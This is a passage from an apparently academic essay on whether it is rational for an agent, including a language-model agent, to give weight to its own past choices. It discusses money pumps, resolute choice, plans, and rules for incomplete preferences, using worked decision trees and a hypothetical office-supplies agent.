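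*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) makes an argument with much the same structure about people who prefer to bet on odds they know. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball from each. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from the known urn is red than one that pays $100 if the ball from the unknown urn is red. It also prefers the known urn when the tickets pay on black.

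Now suppose someone will tell the agent whether the two balls match. If they match, the two red tickets pay the same, as do the two black tickets, so the agent no longer has reason to prefer the known urn. If they don't match, a red ball from the known urn means a black ball from the unknown one, so preferring the known urn for red is the same as preferring the unknown urn for black. Whatever the agent is told, at least one of its original preferences will disappear or reverse.

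The agent knows this in advance, so it will pay a small fee to keep its ticket without hearing the news. It expects that if it heard the news, it would exchange the ticket for one it now ranks lower. Yet it could hear the news and keep the ticket for free. The self-anchoring agent likewise pays to avoid a choice that it expects to make badly.

Elga and Gustafsson's proof assumes very little, but it doesn't cover agents who use ambiguity only to break exact ties. Such an agent never pays to avoid ambiguity, and some ordinary expected-utility maximisers would behave exactly as it does. A self-anchoring agent whose bonus only decides exact ties would escape the pumps in this section for the same reason, because it would refuse to pay even the smallest fee. The second premise therefore holds only when the bonus can outweigh a real difference between options.

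Elga and Gustafsson also conclude only conditionally that ambiguity aversion is irrational, if being open to a money pump is a mark of irrationality. They acknowledge that someone still has to answer the many objections to this inference and show that suitable preferences are safe from pumps.

### Orderly choices after an arbitrary start

An observer could watch a self-anchoring agent for a long time without noticing anything wrong. After choosing A, an agent with a bonus of 2 behaves just like one that values A at 12 and B at 10. It consistently pays fees below 2 to keep A and refuses fees above 2. If it had happened to start with B, its choices would have been just as consistent but would have implied the opposite preference.

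In 2003 the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a similar pattern in people and called it "coherent arbitrariness". They asked students whether they would buy various goods at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay for each. Students with higher digits tended to name higher prices, yet they still priced the better of two similar goods above the other. The arbitrary number seemed to affect the general level of their valuations, while the differences between goods stayed sensible.

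Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results, and some found it much weaker, so the original experiment is a poor guide to the effect's size. It is also only indirect evidence about self-anchoring, because the starting number came from outside, although the students did make a choice about it before naming their prices. The experiment is more useful as a warning that people or models can pass a consistency test even if their answers all depend on an arbitrary starting point.

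A change in prices can reveal the bonus within a single run. If A stays at 10 and B rises to 12.5, the agent switches to B, and the bonus now applies to B. If B then falls to 11, or even to 9, the agent stays with B. With A at 10, the agent switches to B only when B is worth more than 12, and returns to A only when B is worth less than 8. No fixed ranking of A and B explains both thresholds, unless switching has a real cost.

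### Putting the history into the outcome

A defender of self-anchoring can reply that the agent never lost anything. Perhaps it valued "A again" at 12, and 1 was a fair price for keeping it. On this description there is no dominated plan, because the seller offered an outcome the agent preferred.

Hammond treats everything relevant that happens along a path through the tree as part of that path's final consequence. Grilo's summary lists regret, sunk costs and even the decision process as possible parts. An agent that cares about its past choices can therefore satisfy the consequentialist requirement if the consequences include those choices.

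But such consequences conflict with Hammond's requirement that the norm cover every logically possible tree. His proof assumes that any consequence can come at the end of any branch, whereas "A, chosen again" can't come at the end of a branch on which nobody chose A before. If outcomes include their own history, many of the trees required for the proof are impossible. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes the same point about its own pumps, which may not be possible decision problems if outcomes include information about the rest of the tree.

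Without a limit on redescription, this defence could excuse almost any behaviour. The professor who has paid the dean three times could say that he wanted "A after a trip round the contracts". Broome therefore proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The indifference test in *Money-Pump Arguments* is a version of this limit.

The book illustrates this with a man choosing between staying at home, visiting Rome and going mountaineering. He prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering. But when the only alternative to home is mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. We can remove the circularity by treating a cowardly stay at home and an ordinary one as different options, and we may do this because it is reasonable to care about being a coward. A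 difference in the list of alternatives would not be enough to justify the distinction.

The office-supplies agent might have good reasons to use the same supplier again, such as making the invoices easier to check or earning a reputation as a reliable customer. Those reasons would make that supplier the better option, so staying with it would not be self-anchoring. The remaining case is an agent that wants to repeat its choice for no further reason. Whether its bonus counts as a value or a mistake depends on whether it can be rational to want that.

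*Money-Pump Arguments* says it can't, and admits that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. This concession weakens the incoherence argument. The pumps show that an agent with a bonus loses out if the bonus isn't part of what it values, but they can't show that this condition holds. Someone who thinks past decisions sometimes matter in themselves can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion that self-anchoring is incoherent.

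Two tests may offer some evidence on the question for a language model. If the model values steadiness, it should perhaps be willing to say so when asked in a fresh conversation, and to give something up for it before it has made any choice. If the bonus appears only when an earlier answer is in the text, and the model rejects it when asked, "mistake" seems the better description. Neither test settles the matter, because a model's account of its values may be unreliable.

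### Memory and time

People new to money pumps often object that nobody would keep falling for them. The professor would surely notice after paying the dean twice. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues against separability on these grounds. It says that if the rational choice depends only on what lies ahead, the agent has no memory, which is very restrictive.

Gustafsson replies to a proposal of this kind that his argument doesn't depend on poor memory. The agent may remember that it could have had A without the fee, but he says this is no reason to reject A minus the fee now, when A for free is no longer available and nothing else on offer is better.

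He is right that remembering something is different from treating it as a reason. In ordinary life, however, memory gives an agent evidence about what is coming. Two fees in a row suggest a third, and separability permits the agent to act on that expectation because it concerns the future. In pump arguments, the agent is assumed to know every offer in advance, so it can't learn this way.

Memory also protects against some pumps better than others. An agent could refuse any trade that would return it to something it gave up, but with less money. That rule would stop the professor's circle and keep the agent with a negative bonus from paying to return to A. It wouldn't help the agent that pays 1 to keep A each round, because that agent never gives A up. That agent would need to track its total fees and treat the total as a sign that more fees will follow.

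Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, defends a larger role for the past. Gustafsson had argued in 2013 that the series of trades is unnecessary, because a person with circular preferences who is offered all three contracts at once will prefer another to whichever one he picks. Piper replies that a single choice can't reveal a circle. The contract the person picks is the one he most prefers at that time, so any evidence of a circle must come from his choices at other times.

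Piper's reply relies on the view that choices reveal preferences, which Piper does not fully accept. If preferences are instead judgements that exist before the choice, the professor could already have a circular ranking when he sees the three contracts. Gustafsson's shortcut would then seem to work for circular preferences. The shortcut can't work for self-anchoring, because even if one bad choice is enough to object to, it takes two histories to show that an earlier choice caused it.

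Piper also concludes that an agent that cannot remember the past and plan accordingly is not capable of rational choice at all. But needing memory does not justify an agent in giving extra weight to whatever it did last. An agent can use its history in nearly the opposite way, by reviewing its past choices to find and correct a pattern.

### Whether exploiters have to exist

Few people ever meet anyone like the dean, but *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. If a set of preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, the preferences are at fault in every situation. The book says it is not trying to show that such preferences are likely to have bad effects.

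That reply protects the claim about rationality but makes it less important in practice. An agent open to money pumps that nobody will ever build may do perfectly well, and its developers might reasonably worry about other things first. The fee for keeping A is more worrying, however, because nobody has to devise a scheme to collect it. If Northgate raises its prices a little above Southgate's, an agent with a bonus of 2 will go on paying up to 2 extra per order. Northgate need not know anything about the agent, only that it has kept the account despite its higher prices.

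A direct test on a language model could be fairly simple. The experimenter would give the model a budget, state that A and B are equally good, and announce all the offers in advance. The record would show an arbitrary first choice of A in half the runs and of B in the other half. The model could then pay to keep that option or swap it for the other for free. Separate runs with no earlier choice would check that the model ranks the two equally.

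The test would have to allow for chance, because language models choose probabilistically. Suppose a model follows the logit rule, values A and B equally, and has no bonus for its last choice. It would still pay a fee of 1 on the logit scale to keep that choice 27% of the time. Over five rounds, with the offers ending once it swaps, it would lose about 0.4 on average. With a bonus of 2, it would pay 73% of the time and lose about 2.2. Self-anchoring would account for only the difference, about 1.8. The experimenter would also have to charge for swapping in some runs, since a model that avoids its last choice would rarely pay to keep it but might pay repeatedly to leave it.

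## The case that self-anchoring is rational commitment

The incoherence argument concerns what an agent can lose by giving weight to its past choices. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen argued that an agent can also lose by ignoring them. An agent that can keep to a plan, he argued, does better by its own standards than one that has to foresee its own change of course and use resources to prevent it.

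McClennen accepts the practical test behind money pumps. According to Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen counts a principle as a requirement of rationality only if breaking it makes an agent pursue its aims less effectively than it could have in the same circumstances. He applies this test to separability, which requires an agent to disregard its past. Separability fails the test if an agent can ignore it and lose nothing, while agents that respect it end up paying.

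### One tree and three agents

McClennen's example is an agent that prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing. It also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, because it will probably get nothing either way and so chooses the larger prize. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces the example to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The example closely resembles the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people make those choices in a way that expected utility theory rules out.

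No single set of utilities fits both of the agent's preferences. Preferring the certain $2,400 implies

u($2,400) > (33/34)·u($2,500) + (1/34)·u($0).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and adding 0.66·u($0) gives

0.34·u($2,400) + 0.66·u($0) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.67·u($0).

An expected-utility maximiser would therefore also prefer the 34% chance of $2,400, but this agent prefers the other lottery. It violates independence, because mixing both options with the same 66% chance of nothing reverses its ranking.

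The agent gets into trouble only when it has to choose twice:

```
Start
 ├─ wait ────> 66%: $0
 │             34%: choose again
 │                   ├─ gamble ───> 33/34 chance of $2,500, otherwise $0
 │                   └─ take cash ─> $2,400
 └─ settle ──> 66%: $1
               34%: $2,401
```

Suppose the same draw decides both branches. Settling then pays exactly $1 more than waiting and taking the cash, however the draw turns out.

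At the start, waiting and then gambling offers a 33% chance of $2,500, the agent's favourite prospect, so a myopic agent waits. If it wins the draw, it must choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that might leave it with nothing, and it takes the cash. Its two choices together give it a 34% chance of $2,400. This plan is dominated, because settling would have paid $1 more in every case.

A sophisticated agent predicts that it would take the cash, so it rules out the gamble and settles. It keeps the extra dollar but misses the prospect it liked best, even though the decision tree allows it to wait and then gamble.

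The resolute agent waits, and if it wins the draw, it gambles as planned. This gives it the 33% chance of $2,500. To do this, it has to turn down $2,400 that it would have taken if someone had offered it the same two options without the draw first. There is a 1% chance that it will turn down the cash and then lose the gamble.

Suppose a broker offers at the start to hold the agent to the gamble for a $1 fee. The sophisticated agent will pay if it prefers its favourite prospect minus $1 to settling.

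| Agent | Draw fails (66%) | Draw succeeds (34%) |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | $0 | $2,400 |
| Sophisticated, without the broker | $1 | $2,401 |
| Sophisticated, with the broker | −$1 | 33/34 chance of $2,499, otherwise −$1 |
| Resolute | $0 | 33/34 chance of $2,500, otherwise $0 |

*Money-Pump Arguments* uses a similar decision tree to argue that violating independence is irrational, because the agent pays for a gamble it could have had for free. McClennen can agree that paying is a mistake. But a resolute agent with the same preferences doesn't pay, so the preferences alone can't explain the payment. An agent with these preferences pays only if it also abandons its plan at the later choice.

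### Which requirement to give up

McClennen breaks the standard view of rational choice over time into four conditions, which Lotito sets out formally. In plain words:

- When a single choice at the start settles everything, a plan is acceptable exactly when the prospect it leads to is acceptable.
- It makes no difference whether the agent carries out a plan step by step or sets up a mechanism at the start that carries it out.
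- The agent later does what it planned to do, unless it learns something new.
- At any later point, the agent chooses as it would if it faced the remaining options as a fresh problem.

An agent with the preferences in the example can't satisfy all four conditions. The myopic agent breaks its plan. The sophisticated agent would press a button that carried out "wait, then gamble", but it rejects the same plan when it has to take the steps itself, so it has a use for the broker. The resolute agent violates only the last condition, separability. Hammond concludes that the agent should have had different preferences. McClennen keeps the preferences and drops separability, arguing that this causes the agent no practical difficulty.

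Whether this causes a difficulty depends on when one judges the agent's choice. Judged from the start, the resolute agent gets what it most wants. But after a successful draw, it gives up $2,400 for something it would rank lower in a fresh choice. A defender of separability can say that McClennen has judged the choice only from the start.

McClennen's partial answer treats the agent as a series of selves, one for each time it chooses. According to Lotito, McClennen expects an agent to carry out a resolute plan when failing to do so would leave both its earlier and its later selves worse off. The tree without the broker doesn't meet this condition, because after a successful draw the sophisticated agent has $2,401 for certain, which the later self prefers to the gamble. With the broker, both selves gain from resoluteness, because the alternative is the same gamble minus a dollar. McClennen's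 case is therefore strongest where an agent would otherwise pay to restrict its own later choices.

A similar bargain can arise when an agent's preferences change during the day. Suppose it can stop in the morning with outcome d, stop at noon with c, or go on to the evening and choose between b and a. In the morning and evening it ranks the outcomes b, a, d, c, from best to worst. At noon it ranks them a, d, c, b. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would choose b in the evening, so it would stop at noon with c to avoid b. It should therefore stop in the morning with d, which it prefers to c. Yet it prefers a to d at all three times, and it can reach a if it will forgo b in the evening.

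Lotito analyses this case as a game between two players and finds that some games have two outcomes that both players prefer to the sophisticated one. The rule "do what is better for every self" doesn't settle which of the two to choose, and Lotito suggests that a theory of bargaining might. So even an agent that is willing to keep its plans may need another way to decide which plan to make.

### Risks the agent has already run

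The economist Mark Machina defends a similar choice without asking the agent to defer to its earlier self. His argument is easiest to follow with an example from 1968 by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get a prize, Q. If you draw a white one, you choose between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

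Raiffa expected people to say that their choice after a white ball should not depend on Q, the prize for an orange ball. But someone with the preferences that Allais described plans to take the certain million if Q is $1 million and to gamble if Q is nothing. Taking the certain million removes all risk from the whole lottery when Q is $1 million, but the lottery is risky either way when Q is nothing.

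Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replies that the answer can reasonably be yes. A risk that the agent ran but that didn't come true is, in a phrase Lotito quotes, "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and what someone has consumed can affect what they want next, as lunch affects what they want for dinner. In symbols, let V rank whole lotteries. After a white ball, separability has the agent compare its options x by V(x). Machina has it compare them by

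V(Q with probability 0.89; x with probability 0.11),

which is how it compared them before the draw. In McClennen's tree, an agent that follows Machina still compares a 33% chance of $2,500 with a 34% chance of $2,400 after the draw has succeeded. It gambles because it prefers to.

In another of Machina's examples, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather flip a coin than hand it to one of them. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although she has the same options as before the flip, including flipping again. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from that child getting it unfairly, so the mother isn't responding to the past for its own sake.

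That answer works for the mother because we can say that she cares about fairness. It is harder to say why an agent choosing between $2,400 and a gamble would still care about a 66% chance of winning nothing once that risk has passed. Machina can point to the comparison with consumption, but it may not persuade someone who doesn't already find such a concern reasonable.

Lotito regards Machina's and McClennen's models as substantially equivalent, and they do recommend the same choices in these trees. But they differ in a way that matters for self-anchoring. Machina's agent responds to the risks it has run, whoever exposed it to them, so it would still gamble if a colleague had chosen "wait" on its behalf. Its choices depend on its history, but they need not depend on its own earlier decision.

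### Plans for agents with limited time

McClennen assumes agents who know every branch of the tree and can evaluate it instantly, whereas Michael Bratman starts from agents who can't. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people form intentions, and mostly stick to them, because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Someone who decides in January to spend July in Lisbon can book a flight, arrange for a neighbour to water the plants and stop thinking about July. She couldn't do any of this if she reconsidered the trip every week.

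A calculation illustrates the argument from limited time. Suppose that comparing Northgate and Southgate again costs the company $3 in computing and staff time, and that the comparison would find a $20 saving in one week out of twenty. Checking every week would then cost $3 a week and save an average of $1, so the office-supplies agent should normally skip the comparison. It should check when something raises the chance of a $20 saving above 15%, because the expected saving then exceeds the $3 cost.

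The toy rule, with its bonus for the last choice, doesn't save this effort, because an agent following it still works out the value of both suppliers every time and then sometimes rejects the better one. Bratman's defence would apply better to a model that anchored by skipping the comparison.

Coordination also gives an agent reason to keep its plans stable. If the warehouse has arranged its week around Northgate's van, switching to Southgate causes trouble, which the agent should weigh like any other future consequence. But the warehouse can only plan this way if it expects the agent's decisions to last, and others might never rely on an agent that switched suppliers for every small saving. Being steady can therefore be useful before anyone has relied on a particular decision.

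Bratman judges an agent's habits of reconsidering plans by how well they serve the agent over the long run. A good habit can sometimes lead the agent to keep a plan it would have dropped if it had reconsidered. He doesn't claim that deciding to do something creates a reason to do it. If it did, people could give themselves a reason to do something foolish just by intending to do it.

Richard Holton extends this approach to temptation in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). For Holton, a resolution is an intention formed partly to withstand desires one expects to have later. Temptation often affects judgement as well as desire, so someone who starts to reconsider will probably talk themselves out of the resolution. It is therefore reasonable not to reconsider when facing the temptation the resolution was meant to withstand, or when one's judgement is likely to be worse than when one resolved.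 It is reasonable to reconsider if the original reasons no longer hold, if circumstances differ in an important way from what one expected, or if one's earlier reasoning contained a serious mistake.

Holton's account makes better sense of a resolute Ulysses. While the Sirens are singing, Ulysses refuses to reconsider whether to sail on, because he knows that their song will distort his answer. He therefore doesn't have to conclude that he should stay and then sail on regardless.

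The same defence doesn't fit McClennen's tree as well. The agent isn't tempted or confused when it prefers the certain $2,400. It knew from the start that it would have this preference in a fresh choice, and it doesn't think the preference is mistaken. Comparing the two options also takes only a moment, so the agent saves little by not reconsidering. Bratman and Holton explain why an agent should often not reconsider a decision, but McClennen needs the agent to keep its plan even when it does reconsider.

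### Six objections to resoluteness

The chapter "Against Resolute Choice" in *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six accounts of how an agent could keep to a plan and argues that none of them saves the agent from money pumps.

On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows its plan even though it now prefers not to. The book replies that if the agent prefers the $2,400 all things considered, it is irrational to gamble. Gauthier defends the approach on the grounds that carrying out the plan leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted it. That is true when the decision tree includes the broker, since the agent would otherwise have paid $1 for the same gamble. But at the later choice, the agent can no longer choose never to have adopted the plan, and its alternative to gambling is $2,400 in cash. The book cites Bratman for this point, so he supports stable plans but not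 this way of keeping them.

McClennen's best reply is to ask why an agent's present preference among the remaining options should decide what it chooses. If the answer is separability, the objection is circular. But the objection doesn't need separability, because choosing what one disprefers after taking everything into account, including one's plan, seems irrational in its own right. A better defense of resolute choice is that the agent has taken its plan into account and now prefers to gamble. Lotito describes McClennen's agent in both ways, as choosing what it disprefers and as valuing the same options differently inside the tree than in a fresh problem.

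The Revision Approach uses the second description. Making the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it later wants to carry the plan out. Gustafsson objects that if an agent has to change its preferences to escape exploitation, it has conceded that the original ones were at fault. That doesn't seem to follow, because the change can be limited to this decision tree. The agent gambles here without becoming an expected-utility maximiser. In a fresh choice tomorrow, it would again take a certain $2,400, and it would again prefer the 33% chance of $2,500 to the 34% chance of $2,400.

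He also argues that "refuse the offer and revise your preferences" is an extra option that the original decision tree doesn't contain. If we add it, we can also attach a cost to it, and an agent that finds the cost too high can be money-pumped again. Making up one's mind may usually be free, but by the book's standards, one possible situation in which it is expensive is enough to show that the preferences are irrational. This objection is much weaker for someone who cares about how agents fare in practice.

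On the Constraint Approach, an agent that has adopted a plan can no longer depart from it. This seems false of people, who can usually break their plans and sometimes do. It could be true of software, because a developer could write a program that blocks every order to a supplier other than the one in the plan. But the later options would then be gone, so the agent, like Ulysses tied to the mast, would face a different decision tree from the one in the money pump. This objection seems right, but it is no reason for developers to avoid building such constraints.

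The Second-Order Approach gives the agent a preference for being steadfast, on top of its ordinary preferences. The book's objection is that an agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about, so a separate layer adds nothing. A defender can accept this and move steadfastness into the ordinary preferences, which leads to the Fine-Grained Approach.

On that approach, "gamble, as planned" and "take the cash, against the plan" are different outcomes, and the agent prefers the first. *Money-Pump Arguments* again objects that a past decision isn't a reason in itself. The agent's original reasons for its plan either still hold, in which case they count without the past decision, or no longer do. A direct preference against being money pumped doesn't help either. Once the professor refuses to pay the dean's upfront fee, none of the later trades would count as exploitation, so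 he would make them as before. He can therefore foresee that refusing won't let him keep A.

A good reply to part of this objection is that an agent may value keeping its plans because of what that lets it do in future. If it drops one plan whenever a better-looking option appears, it has less reason to trust the next one. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). Someone who wants to go to the theatre more often, but knows he will feel lazy on the night, can buy tickets in advance and rely on his tendency to honour sunk costs to get him there. These benefits depend on future occasions, which an agent making its last ever choice does not have. They show that keeping to plans is often useful, but leave open whether an agent may value it for its own sake.

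The mildest version is the Conservative Approach, which lets an agent leave its plan whenever it prefers to. It therefore can't help in McClennen's tree if the agent prefers the cash when the time comes, and it can't help the professor, who prefers the dean's trades. Gustafsson objects that if an agent doesn't prefer its plan to the alternative, departing from the plan doesn't seem irrational. One can accept this and still hold that the agent is permitted to stay with its plan, and that permission may be all it needs when its preferences are incomplete.

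### Four conditions for commitment

By the definition used here, a resolute agent anchors on itself, because its decision at the start changes its later choice among the same options. So at least some self-anchoring has a serious defence. But the defence depends on what the agent's earlier decision was like, and four conditions follow from it:

1. The agent had a plan that covered the later choice.
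2. It assessed the plan when it adopted it.
3. The plan was its own.
4. It gives the plan up when the facts that supported it change.

The decision tree shows why a plan is needed. The resolute agent gets its favourite prospect because it settled at the start what it would do after a successful draw. A plan in McClennen's sense specifies a choice for each point the agent might reach by following it. When the office-supplies agent chose Northgate for paper, it settled nothing about cables, so it had no decision about cables to keep. The bonus rule still applies, because it depends only on the agent's most recent choice.

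McClennen's agent also keeps its plan because it judged the plan best at the outset. If it had waited by accident, or had picked a branch without comparing them, keeping to its first move would not tend to leave it better off. An agent can assess its options without finding one that is best. It could see that two suppliers are equally good, decide that using one all quarter would keep the invoices simple, and then toss a coin to pick the supplier. It would still have assessed the policy of using only one. Under the bonus rule, by contrast, an agent sticks to a careless choice as firmly as to a careful one.

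Authorship matters because McClennen's bargain is between an agent's earlier and later selves, and the later self has a stake in the earlier one's plans. An agent may also have good reason to follow its manager's plan, but that reason is the manager's authority. The authorship condition is hard to apply to language models, because someone else could have written the record they read. A model that mistakes a forged plan for its own might still be trying in good faith to keep a commitment, but it should at least stop giving the plan weight as its own once it learns of the forgery. The bonus attaches to whatever the record lists as the last choice, whether or not the model made that choice.

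The condition that a commitment should release the agent when the facts change comes from Holton's grounds for reconsidering, and from McClennen's own condition that an agent do what it planned unless it learns something new. The bonus rule doesn't fully meet this condition, because it responds only to the size of the gap between the suppliers. The agent will still leave Northgate for a good enough offer. But suppose it chose Northgate for its faster delivery, and Northgate then slows down until the two suppliers are equally good. The reason for the choice is gone, so a committed agent would compare the suppliers again and might pick either one. The agent with a bonus still adds 1 to Northgate's score and stays.

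An agent could still adopt the bonus rule as a policy. It might notice that it keeps switching suppliers over tiny differences, work out that every switch takes an hour of somebody's time, and decide to switch only for a saving of more than $10. It would then have a plan of its own that covers later orders, and it could drop the policy if switching became quick. Its behaviour might look the same as mere stickiness for months, so to tell the difference, observers would have to change the plan, the reasons or the record and see whether the agent's choices change too. If the developer adopted the policy and built it into the agent, the commitment would be the developer's.

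Without such a policy, the bonus doesn't help even in the tree that best supports resolute choice. An agent that follows the bonus rule without looking ahead chooses to wait. If the draw succeeds, it has to choose between the gamble and the cash. It has chosen neither before, so neither gets the bonus. It takes the $2,400 and, like the myopic agent, ends up $1 worse off than if it had settled. To get the resolute agent's result, the rule would have to attach the bonus to the option the agent planned to choose, and the bonus would have to outweigh the agent's preference for certainty.

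## The case that history may settle what preferences leave open

An agent with incomplete preferences often faces options it can't rank. The third position is that the agent's past choices may decide between them, as long as those choices never override a preference.

Suppose the office-supplies agent cares about fast delivery and about how suppliers treat their workers, and has no fixed rate for trading one for the other. Northgate delivers faster, and Southgate treats its workers better. Let A be a Northgate contract at $40 a month, A− the same contract at $45, and B a Southgate contract at $40. The agent prefers A to A−, but it ranks B neither above nor below either of them, because a $5 difference isn't enough to settle a comparison between speed and working conditions.

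### The swap that costs five dollars

The agent has A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A−, which is worse than A because Northgate charges returning customers more. The agent knows all this in advance.

```
Start with A
 ├─ keep A ──────> A
 └─ swap for B
     ├─ keep B ──> B
     └─ swap ────> A−
```

The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may swap A for B. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may then swap B for A−. It ends up with its original contract but paying $5 a month more. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this form in 1997, and Abraham's wasted journey to the mountain has much the same structure.

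The professor's preferences required every trade he made, whereas this agent's preferences permit the loss without requiring it. If the agent tossed a fair coin at each choice, it would end up with A− a quarter of the time. It could also avoid A− altogether without ever acting against a preference.

But it needs some record of its past to do so reliably. At the second choice, an agent that considers only B and A− has no reason to reject A−. If it remembers giving up A, it can see that A− is worse than what it had, and keep B. An agent that started with B and never had A could take A− without loss. The right choice between B and A− therefore depends on the agent's history, so this is self-anchoring by the definition used here.

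The agent could plan at the outset to swap once and then stop, but its preferences alone would give it no reason to stop at the second choice. It would still have to remember the plan or what it gave up.

We don't usually blame a set of preferences for a mistake that the agent can avoid without giving up anything it prefers, and here the agent needs only memory to avoid a sure loss. A defender of completeness can answer that preferences are already at fault if they permit a sure loss, whether or not the agent incurs it, but that seems too strong.

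### Keeping what one has

People often keep what they have even when they would have been equally happy to start with something else. In a 1989 experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, 89% of people given a coffee mug kept it when they could swap it for a chocolate bar, and 90% of those given the chocolate kept the chocolate. In another group, who could choose freely between the two, 56% took the mug.

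Behavioural economists usually explain this by letting people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several different agents. It then becomes impossible to judge whether a decision made the person better or worse off. He suggests that the preferences may stay the same but be incomplete. Someone who can't rank the mug against the chocolate can sensibly keep whichever they have. (Knetsch handed out the goods, so his experiment shows history-dependent choice and not self-anchoring, but the same explanation would work for something a person had chosen.)

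An agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers can look as if its preferences run in a circle. Suppose we watch the buyer on three occasions:

- It has A− and can swap for B. It keeps A−.
- It has B and can swap for A. It keeps B.
- It has A− and can swap for A. It takes A.

If we read each choice as a preference, the agent ranks A− over B, B over A, and A over A−. Yet each trade gives it something it prefers to what it had, so it always ends up with its starting contract or a better one, as long as its underlying preferences contain no circle. Mandler defends choices of this kind in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). In *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), he again argues that incomplete judgements about welfare and intransitive choices need not harm a person.

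None of this applies to an agent that is exactly indifferent. If the buyer ranked A and B equal, it would also prefer B to A−, so it would refuse the second swap without consulting its past. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, uses this difference to tell indifference from the lack of a ranking, which a single choice can't do. In a series of trades, swaps among options an agent is indifferent between never leave it worse off, but swaps between unranked options can.

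*Choices without preferences* (2025) applies incomplete preferences to a wider set of apparent anomalies, including the sunk cost effect and coherent arbitrariness. In coherent arbitrariness, students' prices followed the digits of their social security numbers. One possible account is that a student with no exact price in mind for a bottle of wine can reasonably name any figure within a range, and an arbitrary number may decide which. After naming it, the student should still price a better bottle higher. This would explain why the prices were orderly after an arbitrary start, but only if the students' ranges were wide enough to include the prices they named.

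Always keeping the status quo has a drawback, though. Suppose Northgate tries to win customers back from Southgate by charging them $35 instead of $45, and call this contract A+. The agent prefers A+ to A but can get it only by swapping A for B first. If it trades only for something it strictly prefers, it refuses B and stays at $40. It has then followed a dominated plan, even though it hasn't paid anyone for something it could have had for free.

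### Rules that remember and plan

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a less restrictive rule, under which an agent shouldn't choose anything it strictly disprefers to an option it has already turned down. The buyer may swap A for B, but it can't take A− afterwards.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, assuming its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. It would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule excludes Y, so the agent must take Z. Z can't be worse than Y, because then it would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and the agent would have had no reason to turn X down. So whenever the rule excludes an option, the agent has another that isn't worse.

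The assumption about knowing the offers matters. Suppose the agent swaps A for B and Southgate unexpectedly goes bankrupt, leaving the agent to choose between Northgate at $45 and Northgate at $50. Both are worse than A, so the rule, read literally, forbids both. The rule needs an exception for losses the agent can no longer avoid.

It also depends only on past choices, so it doesn't require the buyer to make the first swap on the way to A+. In a discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, Thornley gives a more general version called the Caprice Rule. It represents incomplete preferences by several utility functions, such as one that puts more weight on speed and one that puts more on working conditions. An agent shouldn't make a series of trades if another available series would do at least as well on every function and better on at least one. It may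 choose arbitrarily among the rest.

Sami Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality, from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), combines memory with planning in a more formal way. At each decision point, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the plans it can still carry out.
2. It drops every plan whose result it strictly disprefers to that of another plan on the list. It then drops any plan that it ranks exactly equal to a dropped one, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.
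3. It recalls which plans survived step 2 at the start. If any of those are still on the list, it drops the others.
4. It follows any plan that remains.

Step 2 is a rule called Strong Maximality, from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The part about equal plans matters only for agents whose preferences aren't fully transitive, so it makes no difference to the buyer.

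In the tree with A−, the plans that survive at the start are those leading to A and B, because the agent prefers A to A−. If the agent swaps, it can then reach only B or A−, and both survive step 2 because it ranks neither above the other. Step 3 drops A−, which failed at the start, so the agent keeps B. After Southgate's bankruptcy, no plan that survived at the start would remain for step 3 to favour, so the agent would take Northgate at $45.

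In the tree with A+, the agent starts by ruling out the plan to keep A, because A+ is better. It therefore swaps A for B. It may then keep B or go on to A+, since it can't rank those two and ruled out neither at the start. The table lists the possible results of each rule.

| Rule | Results if Northgate then charges $45 (A−) | Results if Northgate then charges $35 (A+) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely when options are unranked, without memory or foresight | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
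| Trade only for something strictly better | A | A |
| Thornley's history rule | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A+ |

### What the theorems assume and prove

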